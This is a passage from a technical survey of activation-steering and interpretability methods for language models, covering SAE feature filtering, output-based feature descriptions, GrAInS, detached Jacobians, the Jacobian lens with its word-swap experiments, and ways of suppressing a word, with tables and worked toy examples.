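| SAE features, AxBench's own result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output score ≥ 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering vector trained with labels | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

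Arad and colleagues describe the gain from filtering as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their filtered result with AxBench's original one. Their unfiltered rerun already scored well above the original, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the language model that grades responses is inconsistent. Compared with that rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

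The comparison with supervised methods is also uneven. AxBench pairs each concept with one SAE feature, so removing a weak feature removes its concept from the average, while the other methods' averages still cover every concept. The filter is good at finding features that work, but it may leave no feature for the concept a user wants. Prompting scored about twice as high as the best SAE result.

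Gong and colleagues' much larger gains from keeping only effective features support the same conclusion. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also supports it, having found that the features whose activations best predict a behavior aren't the best ones to steer with. SAEs sometimes split one concept across several similar features, so the paper recommends considering those similar features as well. Arad and colleagues tested features only one at a time, and only in the residual stream.

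### Describing a feature by what it promotes

The same problem affects the labels researchers give to features. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a feature that is active on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it made the model write about war. Neither fact alone explains the feature, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

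They compared three ways of collecting evidence, and in each case had GPT-4o mini turn the evidence into a description:

- MaxAct uses texts that strongly activate the feature, which is the usual method.
- VocabProj uses the top and bottom 50 tokens from the logit lens.
- TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 random texts, averages the change in every token's logit over all positions, and uses the tokens whose logits changed most.

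Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether a description captured a feature's effect on the output by showing three sets of generated texts to a second language model, which acted as a judge. They generated one set by amplifying the described feature in the model under study, and the other two by amplifying random features. The judge had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2, the judge picked correctly 49.2% of the time with descriptions from MaxAct, 54.9% with those from TokenChange and 56.5% with those from VocabProj, each plus or minus about 2.2 points. MaxAct descriptions were better at predicting which texts activate a feature. Descriptions that combined all three kinds of evidence did best overall.

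The gap of 6 to 7 points is modest, and for many features the choice of method makes little difference. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output-based VocabProj description was a more general version of the MaxAct one, and for another 23 they covered different but compatible aspects. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

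Gong and colleagues also described features from the texts that activate them, so these results matter for their supposedly unrelated pairs. A feature that responds to prices might also promote city names, for example, which a description of its inputs would not show. Adding its direction would then make "Tokyo" more likely simply because Tokyo is a city. Describing both features in each pair by their effect on the output would test for this. It would take little compute, since VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication per feature.

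Output-based descriptions can't easily capture a feature that tracks something other than words, such as a position in the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also gave the describing model both promoted and suppressed tokens, and their evaluation didn't distinguish between them, so we can't tell from a good score whether a feature promotes or suppresses a word.

### GrAInS: finding the words behind a preference

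With an SAE, a researcher has to search existing features for one that produces the right output. GrAInS (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) starts from the output instead. It needs pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one not, such as a true answer and a common misconception. Nguyen and colleagues presented it at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

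For a prompt x, the quantity to differentiate is

f(x) = log P(y_pos | x) − log P(y_neg | x)

where y_pos is the preferred answer and y_neg is the other one. If the model gives them probabilities of 2% and 8%, f is log(0.02/0.08), or about −1.39. When both answers are single tokens, log Z cancels and f is just the difference between their logits.

GrAInS uses the gradient of f with respect to the *input* embeddings to find which words in the prompt drive the preference. This gradient runs through the whole model, whereas an input-side token gradient vector covers only the layers below the steered one and an output-side vector covers only the layers above it. For single-token answers to a one-token prompt, the gradient would be KᵀJᵀ(u_pos − u_neg), where K is the Jacobian of the layers below and J is the Jacobian of the layers above.

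An ordinary gradient can miss an important word. Suppose f rises in proportion to some input x until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the derivative is zero, although the input is responsible for the entire rise. Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the derivative along a straight path from a neutral baseline b to the real input:

IG = (x − b) × (average derivative along the path)

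With a baseline of 0, the average derivative in the example is 0.5, so the integrated gradient is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full rise. GrAInS applies the formula to each coordinate of a token's embedding and adds the results to get one score per token. A positive score means the token favors the preferred answer, and a negative score means it favors the other answer. For the text-only models, Nguyen and colleagues approximated the average derivative with just five points along the path.

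They then built a vector for each layer:

1. In each prompt, select the three tokens with the highest positive scores and the three with the most negative scores.
2. Replace the positive tokens with the neutral baseline, rerun the model, and subtract the new activation at the last position from the original one. Do the same separately for the negative tokens.
3. Collect both kinds of difference over 50 examples, and find the first principal component of each kind. This is the direction along which the differences vary most.
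4. Subtract the negative component from the positive one to get the steering vector v.

Principal components have no natural sign, because v and −v describe the same line. Anyone implementing step 3 must therefore also make sure that each component points in the intended direction.

During generation, GrAInS adds the vector at every layer and position, then restores the activation's original length:

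h_new = (h + λv) × ‖h‖ / ‖h + λv‖

The rescaling keeps the state from growing but doesn't limit how far the state can turn. As λ increases, h_new still approaches the direction of v, and the prompt matters less. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy peaked at λ = 6 for Llama and λ = 10 for Qwen.

GrAInS uses gradients only to choose which words to mask. It computes the vector from differences between activations, as in Turner and colleagues' activation addition, and the vector is not guaranteed to have a first-order effect on any word's logit.

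### What GrAInS achieved

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a similar-sized model from Alibaba. The table's three-test average is the mean multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA, Toxigen (toxicity) and FaithEval (keeping to the information in the prompt). They also used MMLU, a broad exam, to check whether steering damages general knowledge.

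| Method | TruthfulQA, Llama | TruthfulQA, Qwen | Three-test average, Llama | Three-test average, Qwen | MMLU, Llama | MMLU, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2% | 51.4% | 51.1% | 55.5% | 69.3% | 74.6% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 40.7% | 56.9% | 56.5% | 60.6% | 67.7% | 72.2% |
| In-context vectors | 39.7% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 58.8% | 69.2% | 74.4% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 44.6% | 56.7% | 57.6% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 62.9% |
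| GrAInS | 47.4% | 59.9% | 59.8% | 62.3% | 69.2% | 74.3% |

GrAInS had the best averages and barely lowered MMLU scores. Contrastive activation addition, which steers with differences between activations for good and bad answers, came closest on Llama but lowered MMLU scores sharply. Nguyen and colleagues tuned the baselines for performance on the target tasks, so a weaker setting might have lowered MMLU scores less.

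They also tested models that take images as well as text. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, GrAInS cut the rate of hallucinated answers from 62.4% to 51.4%, while the best competing method cut it to 56.5%. Fine-tuning did better on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a rate of 46.1% against 47.3% for GrAInS, and it was also ahead by 0.2 points for Qwen on FaithEval.

Nguyen and colleagues also masked random tokens, which shows how much the gradients contribute. The resulting vectors still raised Llama's TruthfulQA accuracy from 34.2% to 38.5%. Choosing the tokens by ordinary gradients raised it to 41.7%, and integrated gradients raised it to 47.4%. Roughly a third of the gain from integrated gradients therefore didn't depend on choosing the right tokens. Gong and colleagues didn't include such a random baseline in their tests on Llama.

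The vectors also worked on other data. A vector built from Toxigen lowered Qwen's toxicity score from 4.18 to 1.15 on a different set of prompts, while contrastive activation addition lowered it to 2.89. Nguyen and colleagues needed about a minute and a half to build the TruthfulQA vectors, and steering slowed generation by less than 4%. But their tests concern preferences between whole answers, so they don't show which individual words became more or less likely.

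### The detached Jacobian

GrAInS averages gradients along a path instead of relying on the gradient at a single point. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) uses a single point but changes what the derivative measures. It turns the entire computation behind one prediction into a set of matrices, one for each input token.

It works because each nonlinear step in many current models multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input:

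- RMSNorm multiplies the vector by 1 divided by its size.
- The activation function Swish multiplies x by sigmoid(x), a number between 0 and 1.
- Attention multiplies the value vectors by weights that come from a softmax.

Golden runs the model on a prompt and freezes these factors at the values they take there. With the factors constant and no added offsets in the layers, everything that remains is linear. Differentiating this frozen model gives the detached Jacobian, J⁺, and

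y = Σ J⁺_i x_i, summed over the input tokens

where x_i is the embedding of token i and y is the final state from which the model predicts the next token. On models up to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³, which is essentially rounding error.

The difference between an ordinary Jacobian and one with frozen factors is visible in a single Swish function, x · sigmoid(x). At x = 2, sigmoid(x) is about 0.881, so the output is about 1.762. The table compares the frozen factor, 0.881, with the ordinary derivative, which also accounts for the change in sigmoid(x).

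| | Slope at x = 2 | Slope × 2 (true output: 1.762) | Predicted change from x = 2 to 2.1 (true change: 0.109) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen factor | 0.881 | 1.762 | 0.088 |
| Ordinary derivative | 1.091 | 2.182 | 0.109 |

The frozen factor reproduces the output exactly but underestimates the effect of a small change to the state. Steering changes the state, so the ordinary Jacobian is the right one for predicting the first-order effect of a small push, even though it doesn't reproduce the output exactly.

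Golden states in both versions of the paper that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the exact input where it was computed, although the first version's title, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, suggests that the map also holds near the original prompt. Exactness at one input is a weak result by itself, because for any nonzero x and any y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² sends x exactly to y without containing any information about the model. The detached Jacobian is more informative because it is built from the model's weights and the factors the model actually used.

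Golden used singular value decomposition to split each of these matrices into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by strength. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few pairs were much stronger than the rest. In Llama 3.2 3B, the strongest input directions corresponded to words like "bridge" and "Marin", and the strongest output directions corresponded to plausible next words like "most" and "first".

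### Inserting the Golden Gate Bridge

To steer, Golden computed the detached Jacobian of an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the model completes with "Bridge". The next step was to apply the same matrices to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt and mix the result into that prompt's own activation:

h_mixed = λ h_new + (1 − λ) J⁺_steer x_new

At λ = 1 the activation is unchanged, and smaller values give more weight to the bridge.

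Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Given a prompt about a trip to Arizona, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about a fictional Grand Canyon trail with the bridge's name. Gemma 3 12B described the bridge as a Broadway show.

The inserted term depends on the new prompt because J⁺_steer multiplies x_new. But suppose a single pair of directions dominates J⁺_steer, with input direction r, output direction q and strength s. Then

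J⁺_steer x_new ≈ s (r · x_new) q

The matrix would add nearly the same direction q to every prompt, varying only the amount. To the extent that this holds, it would act much like an ordinary steering vector whose strength depends on the prompt.

In a 2026 comment comparing the detached Jacobian with the Jacobian lens, Golden argues that these matrices steer well because they are exact rather than approximate. That doesn't follow, since they are exact only for "The Golden Gate" and the experiment applies them to other prompts. The paper's three examples are pilot results, with no success rate and no comparison with a matrix from an unrelated phrase, so they show that a matrix can carry a concept into new text but not how reliably.

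### What each method needs

| Method | Labels or examples | SAE | Backward passes | Use beyond one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features chosen by output score (Arad and colleagues) | None | Yes | None | The direction is fixed and was effective across 50 openings |
| Output-based descriptions (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | None | Only for SAE features | None | The description covers a fixed direction, and TokenChange averages over 32 texts |
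| GrAInS (Nguyen and colleagues) | About 50 pairs of answers | No | About five per example, done once | The vector is fixed and also worked on other datasets |
| Detached Jacobian (Golden) | One phrase | No | One per coordinate of the layer for a full matrix | The map is exact only at its own prompt, with three steering examples on others |

Golden's warning that the matrices must be recomputed for every prompt concerns computations that span many layers, and single layers may behave more consistently. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compared the ordinary Jacobians of individual layers across prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, a few directions dominated each Jacobian, and the pattern of strengths was very similar from prompt to prompt. If the dominant directions also stay similar from prompt to prompt when the Jacobian spans many layers,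 then averaging ordinary Jacobians over many texts, as the Jacobian lens does, should preserve what the prompts have in common.

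## July 2026: Averaging a word's gradient over many texts

Averaging a word's gradients over many texts gives one fixed vector that a researcher can add to any prompt. Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic built the Jacobian lens on this idea in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key ones on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

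### One vector for every word

A push to the state at one position can change the final state there and, through attention, at every later position. Gurnee and colleagues average over all of these effects:

J = average of ∂h_final,j / ∂h_layer,i, over many texts and all positions i ≤ j

Here i is the position of the push and j is the position where we measure its effect. The average uses 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, similar to pretraining data. Each text has 8,256 such pairs of positions, so the average covers about 8.3 million Jacobians per layer.

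A token's J-lens vector is its row of W_U J, where W_U is the matrix whose rows are the unembedding vectors. The formula v_t = Jᵀu_t therefore still applies, but J is now an average.

Including later positions matters because a word can be relevant long before the model writes it. "Trumpet" is an unlikely next token after "Miles Davis", but it may well come up a sentence later. A gradient that covered only the next token would mostly miss this connection.

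Each backward pass gives one row of J, so a text needs as many passes as the state has coordinates. For a model with GPT-2-Small's 768 coordinates, the full set of texts would need 768,000 passes. The vector for a single word needs only one pass per text.

The paper's pseudocode adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. If every pair of positions has equal weight in the average, this makes all the vectors about 65 times as long for texts of 128 tokens without changing their directions. A steering strength copied from one implementation could therefore be far too weak or too strong in another.

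### What one text adds to a gradient, and what averaging removes

A gradient from a single text reflects both how the model generally produces a word and what it is computing in that particular text. Suppose a prompt asks for 3² − 2. The model computes nine as a step toward seven, so pushing it toward "nine" makes the answer "seven" more likely. The gradient of "seven" on this prompt therefore points partly toward "nine", although the two words have no such connection in most texts.

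Suppose the first coordinate of the state stands for "seven" and the second for "nine". On the arithmetic prompt, the gradient of "seven" is (1, 2), which points more toward "nine" than toward "seven". On nine other texts, the gradient is (1, 0), so the average over all ten is (1, 0.2). If only one text in a thousand involved this calculation, the average would be (1, 0.002).

Other local effects vary from text to text and partly cancel. If they are independent and average zero, their typical size in the average shrinks by the square root of the number of texts, to about 32% with ten texts and 3% with a thousand. Anything most of the texts share remains, so the choice of texts determines what the average keeps. Hernandez and colleagues' relation maps kept the relation their examples shared, but an average over a thousand varied texts loses most of that relation.

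The averaged vector v_t gives the average effect of a push δ on a word's score. If δ changes the score by u_t · (J₁δ) in one text and u_t · (J₂δ) in another, the average change is u_t · (Jδ), which equals v_t · δ. As Murphy and Brostow note, v_t is therefore the steepest first-order steering direction across contexts. This holds for the score before the final division by σ, which differs from text to text. On any single text, that text's own gradient is at least as steep, so averaging sacrifices some strength on each text to get a vector that works on all of them.

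### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The method is called a lens because it can also read a state without changing it. The lens multiplies the state h by J, applies the model's final normalization and unembedding, and ranks the tokens by their scores. Apart from the normalization, a token's score is v_t · h. The top tokens are those the state would, on average over many contexts, make the model more likely to output.

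Two older lenses replace J with other matrices. The logit lens skips the layers in between by using the identity matrix, which is a good approximation near the end of the model, where few layers remain, but a poor one earlier. The tuned lens uses a matrix and offset for each layer, trained so that the result matches the model's next-token predictions as closely as possible.

Gurnee and colleagues compared all three on a prompt for which the model had to identify Mars before giving its color. They number layers by percentage of depth, from 0 to 100. The top word in the Jacobian lens changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as depth increased. The logit lens showed only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" in the later layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward.

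The tuned lens predicts the answer directly because it learns correlations. When a state represents Mars in a question about color, "red" tends to follow, so predicting "red" early improves the match with the output. The Jacobian measures what a tiny push toward "Mars" would do in an arbitrary text, and few texts contain a question for which that push would make "red" more likely.

A larger comparison used six sets of prompts where the model must work out an intermediate word that is neither in the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens found these words most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets, including multi-step factual questions, and substantial on the other four (translation, order of operations, poetry and typos). The tuned lens did worse than both. Swaps with J-lens vectors (explained below) also changed the model's answer more often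 than swaps with the other lenses' vectors on all three Claude models.

The order reverses when the lenses are used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens did best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was usually worse than even the logit lens. So the top word in a Jacobian-lens reading is not a forecast of the next word, even though the method gets its vectors from the output.

### How much the recipe matters

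The definition leaves several choices open, and Gurnee and colleagues tested the main ones on Sonnet 4.5:

- They measured effects on the final layer's state or on the state one layer earlier. The earlier state gave slightly better readings, perhaps because the last layer mainly adjusts next-token predictions, and they used it as their default for Sonnet 4.5.
- They froze the attention weights, so that a push could change what attention moves but not where it looks. This sometimes made the vectors' effects on the output stronger.
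- They counted effects on the current position only, on later positions only, or on both.
- They combined the texts' Jacobians by their mean or their median. A few texts can have very large derivatives, which affect the mean much more than the median.

The results were fairly similar across these variants. Restricting the kind of text or leaving out certain positions didn't help much either. The default leaves out the last layer, treating it as if it did nothing, so its vectors only approximate the gradients of the logits.

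Averaging a word's gradient over ten texts was enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and increasing the number to a thousand brought only modest gains. The part of the gradient that is shared across texts must therefore be fairly large compared with the part that varies.

### Adding one vector or swapping two

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of a J-lens vector, αv_t, to the state at one or more layers and positions. A negative α steers away from the word. Ablation removes the state's component along v_t.

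To replace one word with another, Gurnee and colleagues use a swap. For a source word s and a target word t, it works like this:

1. Put the two J-lens vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V.
2. Compute c = V†h, where V† is the pseudo-inverse of V. This gives two numbers, c_s and c_t, such that c_s v_s + c_t v_t is as close as possible to h.
3. Exchange the two numbers.
4. Replace c_s v_s + c_t v_t in the state with c_t v_s + c_s v_t, and leave the rest of the state alone.

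Suppose the vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "soccer" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "rugby", and the state is (2.6, 0.8, 5). We can write the state as

2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 5)

so c is 2 for soccer and 1 for rugby. Exchanging them gives

1 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 5) = (2.2, 1.6, 5)

The swap changed the state's inner product with the soccer vector from 2.6 to 2.2, and with the rugby vector from 2.2 to 2.6. This exchange is exact because both vectors have length 1. The third coordinate hasn't changed. Before the swap, 1.2 of rugby's 2.2 came from the overlap between the two vectors, which is why the method uses the pseudo-inverse instead of the inner products.

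A little algebra reduces the swap to a single addition:

δ = (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

In the example, this is 1 × (−0.4, 0.8, 0). A swap is ordinary steering along the difference between two gradients, with a strength that depends on the current state. The push is tiny if the source word is barely present, and it goes toward the source word if the target is already stronger. To first order, the prediction of a word whose gradient overlaps equally with both, as "ball" might with soccer and rugby, should change little on average.

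### Think of a sport

In the first test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. At the colon just before the answer, the Jacobian lens showed "Soccer" strongly in a late layer, and the model then answered "Soccer". When they swapped the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every position, the model answered "Rugby".

They extended this to fourteen categories, including countries, languages and animals. For ten candidate answers per category, the lens's ranking was usually close to that of the model's own logits, and closer still in later layers. They then swapped the model's choice with a random item from the same category that was not already among its ten most likely outputs. The swaps reliably moved the new item toward the top, and in a later comparison it reached the top five in 88% of trials.

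Some success was to be expected, because a J-lens vector is by definition a direction that makes its word more likely. But the vectors came from texts unrelated to these prompts, and a first-order average could easily have failed at the strengths needed to change an answer. The categories make the test easier, because a request for a sport already favors the names of sports, much as Gong and colleagues' test sentences favored the words they wanted to promote. The 88% therefore doesn't measure how often the vector for "Rugby" would work in a text that doesn't call for a sport, such as a recipe.

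### A word that surfaces only when asked for

Steering doesn't always make a word more likely right away. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They wrote the start of the answer, including the claim to have found something, so the model only had to name it. Without steering, its most likely answer was "elephant", which was already near the top of the lens reading at a comma in the user's message.

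They then added the J-lens vector for one concept, such as "lightning", to the activations while the model read the user's message. In most trials, the model named the added concept. It didn't say "lightning" earlier in its answer, where the word would have been out of place.

The vector's effect has to pass through attention, which can carry information from the user's message to the point where the model needs a name. The researchers identified the 1% of attention heads (attention's parallel units) in the relevant layers that best copy J-lens vectors between positions. Disabling these heads cut the rate of correct answers from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads in the same layers did not lower it.

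This experiment helps explain what the average over later positions captures. A J-lens vector can make a word available for later use without making it the next word at every position. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model can notice an implanted thought, because the answer already began with a statement that there was one.

### When one word's vector changes a different word

Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The prompt doesn't contain the word "spider", but the Jacobian lens shows it in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the model's answer to "6".

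The swap uses gradients for "spider" and "ant", but the words whose probabilities we care about are numbers. If we add αv_s on a particular text, the logit of another word w changes by about

α v_s · (J_textᵀ u_w)

where J_text is the Jacobian of that text, not the average. Averaging removed the link between spiders and the number eight from the vector, but the layers above still make that connection when a prompt asks for it. The steering vector is the same for every text, while its side effects depend on what the text is about.

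Gurnee and colleagues tried such swaps on 50 factual questions with one unstated intermediate step. The answer that fit the new intermediate step became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediates started to work earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the later layers were computing a new answer from the new animal. If the swap had promoted the new number directly, because the vector for "spider" overlapped with the one for "8", both kinds of swap should have started to work at the same depth.

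An arithmetic example shows the same thing. To solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 computes 21 and then 42 before reaching 49. When the researchers swapped 42 for 63, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they swapped 21 for 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The vector for "63" promoted different answers on the same prompt, depending on which number it replaced.

In another test, they used various questions about a country, month, animal or number and swapped that word for another of the same kind. When they swapped France for China, for example, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Overall, 76 of 192 swaps made the right new answer the top prediction, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, swaps worked for 42 of 48 country questions and none of the 48 number questions.

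Failures were most common when the original word was weakly present in the state. This is expected from the swap formula, because a small c_s gives a small push. But the single-word vectors may also be a poor match for how the model represents number words, in which case a stronger push would not be enough.

Swaps hardly affected some behavior. Given a Spanish passage and a swap of "Spanish" for "French", the model answered that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for "hello". But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed answers to questions about the language in nearly every trial but left continuations largely unaffected. The model could still use the unedited passage, because the swap covered only the question's tokens, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, since the passage was just as available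 when the model named the wrong language.

### A small part of a concept vector does most of the work

These experiments show that J-lens vectors work, but other directions for the same concept might work just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without using gradients. For each concept, they recorded the model's activation just before it responded to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. This method is close to Turner and colleagues' activation addition.

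They then split each concept vector into two parts. The first is a weighted sum of 16 J-lens vectors, with no negative weights, chosen to match the concept vector as closely as possible, and the second is the remainder. The first part accounts for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. Because variance is proportional to the square of length, this part is about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

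To compare directions fairly, they scaled every push to the same size and repeated the category experiment. They ran a similar experiment on the questions with an unspoken intermediate step, estimating a vector for each intermediate from prompts that implied it in different ways. Here they used 25 J-lens vectors for the first part, which then held roughly 10–15% of the variance. The table shows both results.

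| What the swap used | Category question: new item in the top five | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Part built from J-lens vectors | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers stopped later layers from writing the concept back along the J-lens vectors. The remainder then lost most or all of its effect, so it seems to work mainly by making the model recreate the part they had removed.

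We would expect a low result like the 5% when the task is simply to say the concept's word. The remainder is at right angles to the J-lens vectors in the best-fitting sum, so if the word's own vector is among them, the remainder has no first-order effect on the word's average logit. The two-step questions are a better test because the answer is a different word. On those, the remainder succeeded 28% of the time, less than half as often as the part built from J-lens vectors, even though the remainder holds most of the variance.

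Equal scaling also makes the small J-lens part of a real concept vector about four times as long relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore shows which directions are most effective for a push of a given size, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

When a steering vector is built from a difference between activations, most of that difference may do little to make the model name the concept. That part may still carry information that matters for other behavior, as the Spanish continuations suggest.

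### Where in the model the vectors make sense

Readings from the Jacobian lens were meaningful from about layer 38 to layer 92, on the scale where 100 is the end of the model. In roughly the first third of the model, the scores looked like noise and no words stood out. In the meaningful range, the same word often stayed at the top over several positions in the text, even when it was neither in the text nor about to appear. After layer 92, the top words were mostly predictions of the next token.

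The vectors also change with depth. In the early layers, they nearly all lie in a small part of the space, which leaves less room for different words to have clearly different directions. Their average cosine similarity to the logit lens's vectors starts near zero, rises to about 0.7 over roughly the first 20 layers of the meaningful range, and approaches 1 at the end.

The noise in the early layers might come from the model or from the method. Gurnee and colleagues tested this without the lens by feeding the model mixtures of two countries' embeddings and measuring how close the resulting state was to the state each country's embedding produced alone. In the early layers, the state shifted gradually as the mixture changed. From about layer 38 on, it stayed near one country's state and then jumped to the other's. The model does change at that depth, but the early layers could still hold words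 in a form that an average over so many later layers can't detect.

### The "global workspace" interpretation

The steering results don't depend on the paper's larger claim, which is that J-lens vectors reveal something like a global workspace. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states built from a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. They argue that its contents are similar in that the model can report them, hold them on request, reason with them and use them for many tasks, while routine processing goes on without them. In a short summary of the research, Anthropic calls this a "privileged mental workspace". Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experiences.

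The main objection is that a set of unusually influential directions need not form a single system. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long argue this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses invited by Anthropic. They accept that some representations are available for report and reasoning, but they want more evidence that these share common mechanisms and compete for limited space. A method that looks for directions with large effects on the output will tend to find them even if each works in a different way. In the same collection, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark, though they note that a transformer lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity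 in the brain. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* rejects the approach and calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". The swaps support the narrower claim that these directions affect what the model says and the answers it works out, but they can't settle whether the directions belong to one workspace.

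## 2026: Steering away from a word, and which other words rise

Subtracting a word's gradient from the state lowers that word's logit, but it also raises the logit of every word whose gradient points the other way. In the toy model with Paris, Berlin and apple, adding half of Paris's gradient cuts apple's probability from 6% to 1%. Subtracting it instead raises apple to 32%, although the steering doesn't target fruit. Berlin falls from 47% to 40% when we steer toward Paris and to 41% when we steer away.

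### Subtraction, projection and masking

The simplest way to suppress a word is to subtract its gradient v, with a strength α that the user chooses:

h_new = h − αv

Projection removes only as much of v as the state contains:

h_new = h − ((v · h) / ‖v‖²) v

Masking leaves the state alone and edits the logits:

z_t,new = z_t − s × max(0, a_t)

Here s is a strength, and a_t is the amount that one unit of the concept's direction adds to the logit of token t. For Paris's gradient, a_t is 3.25 for Paris, 2.5 for Berlin and −1 for apple. The max is a gate that replaces negative values with zero, so the mask never raises a logit. Without the gate, masking would give the same result as subtraction here, because everything above the steered layer is linear.

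| Method | Paris | Berlin | apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Subtraction, α = 0.5 | 28% | 41% | 32% |
| Projection | 36% | 46% | 18% |
| Gated mask, s = 0.5 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Lowering only Paris's logit, by 1.625 | 15% | 75% | 10% |

Projection is subtraction with a strength that depends on the state. In this example the strength is 1/3.25, or about 0.31, so every logit changes by about 62% as much as it does with α = 0.5, and apple rises less. Paris still has a probability of 36%, because projection sets its logit to 0, which is between the other two logits, 0.23 and −0.69.

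The two methods differ most when the word isn't present in the state. For example, at the state (1.5, −1), the inner product with Paris's gradient is zero, so projection does nothing and apple stays at 8%, while subtraction with α = 0.5 raises it to 35%. Subtracting a vector at every position of a long text will therefore disturb many predictions unrelated to the word. But when the inner product is negative, projection *adds* some of the vector, which raises the logit of a word that the state was already pushing down.

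The gated mask keeps apple's logit at exactly −1, but apple's probability more than triples. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so the other words gain whatever Paris and Berlin lose. If the words that the gate acts on start with a total probability q, the others can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − q). In the toy model q is 94%, so a large rise is possible, whereas if q were 50%, no other word could more than double.

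The method in the last row of the table changes only Paris's logit, so Berlin and apple keep their original ratio. For any given final probability of Paris, this is the smallest possible change to the distribution as measured by KL divergence, which Stoehr and colleagues used to score faithfulness. It also suppresses Paris more than the other methods do. Subtraction and the gated mask lower Paris's logit by the same 1.625, but they also lower Berlin's, which gives some probability back to Paris. That isn't always a defect, since someone trying to suppress European capitals in general would want Berlin to fall.

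In a real model, adding a vector and subtracting it change even the logits by different amounts, because the leading error in the straight-line estimate, ½ δᵀHδ, has the same sign for δ and −δ. If the first-order change is 1.5 and this term is 0.5, adding the vector raises the logit by 2, but subtracting it lowers the logit by only 1. Masking avoids this error because it acts after the last layer, but for the same reason it can't change what the layers compute or what later positions receive through attention.

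Reversing the sign does work for some vectors trained to promote a concept. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) applied such vectors with negative strengths and subtracted AxBench's concept score from 2, so any response unrelated to the concept gets the highest score. On the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, vectors trained with the paper's own method, RePS, suppressed concepts better than vectors trained by ordinary language modeling. The gap was smaller on Gemma 2. These results are better evidence about suppression than Gong and colleagues' experiments, but the score can't show which words took the concept's place.

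### A publishing concept that promoted "breakpoints"

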